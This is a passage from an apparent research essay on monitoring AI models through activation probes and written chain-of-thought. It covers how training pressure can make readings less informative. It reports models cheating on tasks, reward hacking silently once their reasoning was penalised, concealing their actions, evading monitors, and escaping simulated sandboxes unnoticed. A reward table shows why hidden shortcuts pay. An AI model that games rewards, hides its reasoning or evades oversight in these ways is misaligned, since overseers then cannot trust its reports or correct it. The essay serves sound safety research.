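Peiris (2026) proposes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the directions track situations. A character in a story is usually desperate because few options are left, so a direction derived from such stories may respond to the lack of options. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview fits either view. The desperation reading rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when it found a way to finish, even by cheating. The fall may reflect relief or the model's representation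 that it now had an option.

Peiris thinks other results suggest that the readings track situations rather than emotions. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, its readings for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. The steering results are better evidence for Peiris's view. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more often, with no sign of desperation in its text. Steering it away from calm also made it cheat more, but with visible agitation. If desperation caused the cheating, we might expect to see it in the text, although people can hide desperation too.

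Peiris suggests testing the two views on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic examined these episodes with other tools and found active features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, but did not report the emotion readings. If those readings were flat, a monitor that relied on them would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. But flat readings would not show what the desperation direction represents, because a model could have functional emotions and still conceal things calmly. A more direct test would use stories that separate desperation from a lack of options, such as one about a character who is calm with no options left and another about a character who is desperate despite having many.

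A developer who only wants to predict blackmail may not need to know whether the direction represents desperation or a lack of options, as long as the two occur together. The difference matters more when the developer tries to change the behaviour. If the direction represents an emotion that causes blackmail, making the model calmer should help. Peiris warns that if it mainly reflects a situation, steering towards calm may change the model's tone while it still acts as if it has no other options.

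### When people supply the labels

In the dispute about emotions, researchers at least know what the training stories said. Labels are a bigger problem when people can be wrong about the facts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes this problem, and its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people would see nothing wrong, but the AI may represent the theft internally.

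Suppose developers train a reader to tell from the AI's activations whether the diamond is still there, using people's judgements as labels. The reader could learn to report either what the AI represents about the diamond or what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give the same answer whenever people are right. If people are wrong in two of 100 training cases, the first method matches 98 of the labels and the second matches all 100. Training would then favour the second method, even with more labels from the same people. That method fails whenever the camera deceives people, which is when the developers need the reader.

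A language model learns from human writing, so it probably represents common beliefs as well as facts. Even a simple linear probe could find the direction for either.

Researchers can avoid the problem when they know the truth independently of the labellers' judgement. Ferrara knew which runs contained an alteration because the experiment had introduced it. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose lie detector distinguished two models that gave the same denial, knew which one had the hidden goal. But for much of their training data, they relied on a monitor that read a model's private reasoning to judge whether it was lying, so any mistakes the monitor made carried over into those labels.

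Researchers would still have to apply the probe to states that nobody planted or can check. Perez and Long faced the same problem with self-reports. Internal readings do have one advantage. Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, whereas training a model to describe itself may change the states it is supposed to describe, as Perez and Long noted. If a probe has learned the wrong thing, researchers can fit another to the same activations.

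### Convincing other people

An accurate internal reading may still persuade no one. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a deception probe that gives high scores when a model sees a fake opportunity to escape. If the model does nothing wrong, the score is the only evidence against it. Withdrawing a model is expensive, and the post predicts that the people in charge would not do so on the score alone, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. It expects that evidence will have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

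Even an accurate internal reading is useless if everyone ignores it. Anyone can understand a confession by the model, but that would not necessarily help either, because a sceptic can dismiss it as an imitation of the many stories about dangerous AI in the training data.

A footnote in the post replies that readings could be enough if behaviour supports them fairly directly, for example if a model's decoded reasoning looks malicious and also predicts what the model does. The sleeper-agent probes nearly meet this condition, because researchers could check the probes' scores against the code the models then wrote. An executive who had seen many such predictions come true could take the next one seriously without understanding activations or caring whether the direction's name was exactly right.

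Researchers need examples of the behaviour to build such a record. If a model would misbehave only once, in circumstances that developers can't reproduce, they have no earlier cases from that model to test the probe on. They would have to rely on the probe's record with other models, including some built to misbehave, and MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that models built this way may be unusually easy to read.

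Readings can also help researchers find behavioural evidence. They might follow a high score to a prompt on which the model does something plainly harmful, and then show people the harmful act instead of the score. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, because enough effort may make any model look misaligned. If a model has already sabotaged some work, a reading might help show whether it did so deliberately.

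Some uses of a probe don't require broad agreement that it is reliable. Staff who trust it can take extra precautions with a model it flags, provided these aren't too burdensome. A company could also commit in advance to a particular response if a score passes a threshold. Its managers would then have to judge the method before it had flagged a model they wanted to sell.

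## How training can turn internal states and written reasoning into signals

A company that holds back a model because of a probe's score can train the model until the score falls, train several more models and release one with a lower score, or ignore the score and keep training models to give better answers. Any of these can make the probe's later readings less informative, though at very different speeds.

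The best evidence comes from written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. Models learn to write it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to good answers more likely. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the text as essentially an artefact of this process, though a very useful one for safety.

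When training scores only the answer, it keeps a step of reasoning because that step helps with later ones. Like an ordinary activation, the text is then a signal between parts of the model and a cue for the developer. If the score also depends on how the reasoning looks, the text can become a signal to the developer too.

### Penalising the reasoning

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, such as by writing code that only works on the tests. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the company's safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers that work at length.

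Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from the report. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have wrongly thought it was behaving much better.

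If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80 while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at first and 64% later. The vocabulary changed much more than the number of mentioned shortcuts, so the reasoning probably also became less explicit about some of the shortcuts it still mentioned.

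In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because models often find more shortcuts during training anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns one point, and the model loses 0.6 points whenever a monitor flags its reasoning.

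| What the model does | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 90% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 90% | 10% | 0.84 |

Without the penalty, a shortcut would earn 0.90 whether or not the model mentioned it, so training would not favour silence. With the penalty, honesty earns more than a shortcut the model mentions, as the developer intended, but a shortcut it doesn't mention earns the most.

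Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. In Google's run, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts silently from the start, so there was silent behaviour for training to strengthen. Similarly, the robots that hid their food varied in how often they lit up before selection favoured those that did so less.

This kind of selection is strong because the penalty can affect every attempt the model makes. Schulz describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Less training of this kind may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability. The reviewer mostly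 agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Schulz considers comparing the pressure in such experiments with that in ordinary training an open problem, so we can't yet say how much accidental grading is too much.

### Choosing models by a reading

A developer can keep a lie detector's readings out of every training score and still use them to select which model to release. Suppose 30% of the models a developer trains end up with a hidden goal. The detector flags 90% of these models and 10% of the honest ones, and the developer releases only a model that it doesn't flag. Of 100 models, 66 pass, of which 63 are honest and three have a hidden goal. One reading per model therefore reduces the risk of releasing a model with a hidden goal from 30% to about 4.5%.

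However, the detector is useless against the three bad models that pass. If it makes the same mistake each time, running it again on the released model adds no information. Its 90% detection rate was accurate for the candidates but no longer applies to the models that passed.

The developer also can't tell from a pass how often its training goes wrong. If 90% of its models have a hidden goal, only 18 in 100 pass, and half of those have a hidden goal. It then takes five or six attempts on average to get a pass, compared with one or two if 30% of models have a hidden goal. A pass after many failures therefore deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt, even if the score is identical.

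These figures assume that the developer trains each new model in the same way. In practice, the developer would respond to a failure by changing the training data or the tasks, and a lower score afterwards may mean only that the goal has become harder to detect. Repeated changes strengthen the selection, but even ten rounds of choosing the best of ten models convey at most about 33 bits of information, far less than training on the score can.

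Developers rarely publish the models they discard, so this effect is easier to calculate than to observe. In at least one public case, a company released a model despite finding that its written reasoning revealed less. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. If companies compete mainly on what their models can do, the market selects for ability, and reasoning stays readable only as long as ability depends on it.

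### Training only on the answers

Training can change a model's reasoning even when graders don't see it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to leave a subject out of its answers may start to leave it out of its reasoning too. The score doesn't reward this change in the reasoning. It is a side effect, much as training a model to deny a goal also changes the activations that produce the denial.

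A larger effect comes from models' growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, looked at how each stage of a model's development affects this ability, and also how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. They found that models reason better without writing when they start from a base model with lower perplexity. A base model is one that has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

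$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

The first and usually longest stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so selection for better prediction is very strong. Models that write less of their reasoning are a by-product of this selection. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity write less of their reasoning. These models also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is responsible.

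Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve its ability to reason without writing out the steps. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Looping allows more computation before each token, so the model can do more work that never appears in the text.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems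 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

This weakens one of the main arguments for relying on written reasoning. Schulz proposes a two-part safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would show that a model can't do anything catastrophic without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous plan it wrote out. The argument can work even if models don't report everything faithfully, as long as they can't carry out a dangerous plan without writing out their reasoning. That becomes harder to establish as the limit rises from six minutes to 40.

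Developers can still watch what a model does, but actions may reveal less than reasoning. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

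### Control over what the reasoning contains

When a model does more of its work without writing it down, its written reasoning becomes less informative but not misleading. A developer who sees a short text can at least tell that most of the work happened elsewhere. A model that can control its written reasoning could instead produce a long, plausible text that omits the important part.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out content when researchers told them to, but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

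The increase isn't steady. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. AISI tested control only under explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models edit their reasoning in ordinary use.

An AI model's control over its reasoning is similar to gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data. Skilled website owners leave their text alone if rankings don't depend on it, and an AI model that can edit its reasoning may likewise have no incentive to do so. But if a developer starts to penalise the reasoning, the model can adapt more easily than its predecessors could. Ordinary training may therefore make the same accidental penalty more damaging in later models.

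### What the activations must still contain

Reasoning that a model no longer writes down must still take place in its activations, so probes could become more valuable. Training a model against a monitor that reads activations can make the monitor fail, just as training against a monitor that reads written reasoning can. The main reason to expect activations to stay informative for longer than written reasoning is that a model can't work without them.

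Information theory makes part of this argument exact. Suppose a model steers business customers towards a certain company but treats other users normally. Let $Z$ be the type of customer, $H$ all the model's activations at one layer, and $Y$ the next token it writes. The customer's type can affect the next token only through those activations, so

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;H)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activations must contain at least as much information about the type of customer as the model's next token reveals. No amount of training can remove this requirement while the behaviour remains.

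But the inequality guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the activations. An encrypted letter contains everything in the original, yet someone without the key can't read it. A probe also examines only a small part of what the activations contain. The requirement therefore does much more to keep the information in the activations than to keep it readable by any particular method.

It also covers only what affects the model's behaviour at that moment. A goal that doesn't affect the current answer need not show up in the activations behind that answer, which may be why the lie detector in the earlier example found nothing when the model was talking to free customers. And a model may have to represent that a customer is a business without representing that it is deceiving the business, which is usually what developers would rather know.

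It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice. FAR.AI predicts that models will lose abilities if training suppresses representations they use. In Dingeto's experiments, probes failed after further training even though the information was still recoverable, but that training did not reward concealment. Written reasoning offers a partial comparison. Schulz reports that models of 2025 described their reasoning steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach an answer, and less reliably when they didn't. Even so, with enough training against a monitor, models evaded it. The need to keep computing may make concealment slower and harder without preventing it.

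Activations have one advantage over text. A model that gets better at calculating without writing down the steps can move a calculation from its text into its activations, but it has nowhere comparable to move it after that. If a probe fails, researchers can therefore search the activations again for the same information. To do so, they need new examples with reliable labels, and they will find few of these if the model hides its goals well.

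### Keeping readings out of training

The simplest remedy is not to score models on the readings. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends more generally that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, since it may be fragile.

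Hiding the reasoning from the grader takes little work to set up, and Google's comparison suggests that it can be enough to stop the direct effect. But Google and OpenAI have both graded reasoning by accident, so a developer that relies on this rule needs software that checks what each grader can see, not just a policy.

The larger drawback is that the developer may see a problem but be unable to correct it directly. If the reasoning shows a model exploiting a faulty test, the developer can repair the test, which removes the shortcut without penalising any mention of it. But someone has to find and repair each fault, and if a model has a hidden goal, the tasks may contain no corresponding fault to repair.

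Readings can also get into training through the data. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews what the probes flag, followed by automated investigations and human responders. The paper also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to obfuscate or evade. If a company removes flagged transcripts from its records and trains its next model on the rest, that model learns from honest work and from misbehaviour the monitors missed. Removing the flagged transcripts is still often better than keeping them, but the monitors may do worse on the new model than their past performance suggests.

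A second remedy is to keep some detectors for testing only. In the example of 100 models, three with a hidden goal got past the detector. An equally accurate second detector whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would catch about 2.7 of the three, and the risk among models that passed both would fall to about 0.5%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would catch none. The test detector should therefore differ from the main one as much as possible, such as by using different examples, layers or methods.

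A developer who reserves a reader can't use it to improve the model, or use the examples behind it to improve the main detector. The reader also becomes less independent each time the developer changes the training after a bad test result and tests with it again, because this selects for models that pass. To keep the reader independent, the developer has to treat some failures as reasons to stop, not as feedback for the next attempt. This is hard for the same reason the search engine found it hard to keep underusing its data: the unused information always looks valuable at the time.

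Neither remedy prevents written reasoning from disappearing as models improve. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file these reports with the EU's AI Office. draganover wants all leading companies to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning. Such reports take little effort, but they help only if someone is willing to delay or change a model because of them. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

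### The case for training on readings

The strict rule against training on readings can also make the resulting models less honest than they could be. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detector separated two models that gave identically worded denials. Training that scores only the text has to reward both equally, but training that also used the detector could favour the honest one. For a developer who wants an honest model, it seems wasteful to use this evidence only after training.

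Like the firm that judges employees by output because it wants more of it, a developer might accept a less informative detector in return for a more honest model. The earlier example of shortcuts shows when this bargain pays off. If a reader flags a fraction $f$ of hidden shortcuts and a fraction $a$ of honest attempts, and each flag costs $P$ points, honesty earns more than a hidden shortcut when

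$$f - a > \frac{0.5}{P}$$

The 0.5 is the shortcut's advantage in passing the tests. With the original penalty of 0.6, the reader would have to flag hidden shortcuts at least 83 percentage points more often than honest attempts. With a penalty of 2, a difference of just over 25 points would be enough. A reader that is far from perfect can therefore make honesty the better strategy if the penalty is large enough and false alarms are rare.

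However, training can change $f$. If the model learns a form of shortcut that the reader flags no more often than honest work, no penalty will be large enough to deter it. The developer would then have a dishonest model and a reader that gives it good scores, which is worse than a dishonest model and a reader that still works. Much of the disagreement is about whether training produces honesty or concealment first, which probably depends on the reader, the model and the size of the penalty.

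The outcome also depends on what the developer rewards. A model can avoid a penalty for suspicious readings by becoming unreadable, but it can't earn a reward for informative readings that way. Dingeto used a reward for informative readings, training the readers to recover known facts from the model.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply a similar idea to written reasoning. They reward reasoning $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$, which they measure by mutual information:

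$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The method needs no monitor or labels, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor: one trained to shorten its reasoning, one trained against a monitor, and one trained on artificial documents. Their reasoning became easier to monitor in all three cases. In models without such damage, the method made both monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. The result for the model trained against a monitor is the most encouraging, because it suggests that a developer may be able to repair some of the harm after penalising reasoning.

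Reasoning can predict a model's output without explaining it, however. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, its answer carries one bit of information. Reasoning that consists only of "I will answer yes" conveys that whole bit but reveals nothing about the motive. This matters more for hidden goals than for shortcuts. A shortcut is part of the output, so reasoning that predicted the output in detail would have to reveal it. With a hidden goal, the output may be an ordinary-looking denial, which reasoning could predict without revealing the goal.

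Under this training, the reasoning is a signal by design, so its accuracy depends on the reward and the developer can no longer treat it as something the model wrote only for its own use. A good test would be to reward one kind of reading in small models with known hidden goals, then check whether readers that played no part in the training get better or worse at finding those goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could make such comparisons more exact. If researchers treated readable and unreadable versions of the same misbehaviour as separate traits, they could measure how strongly a given penalty favours each before a developer uses it on a model intended for release.
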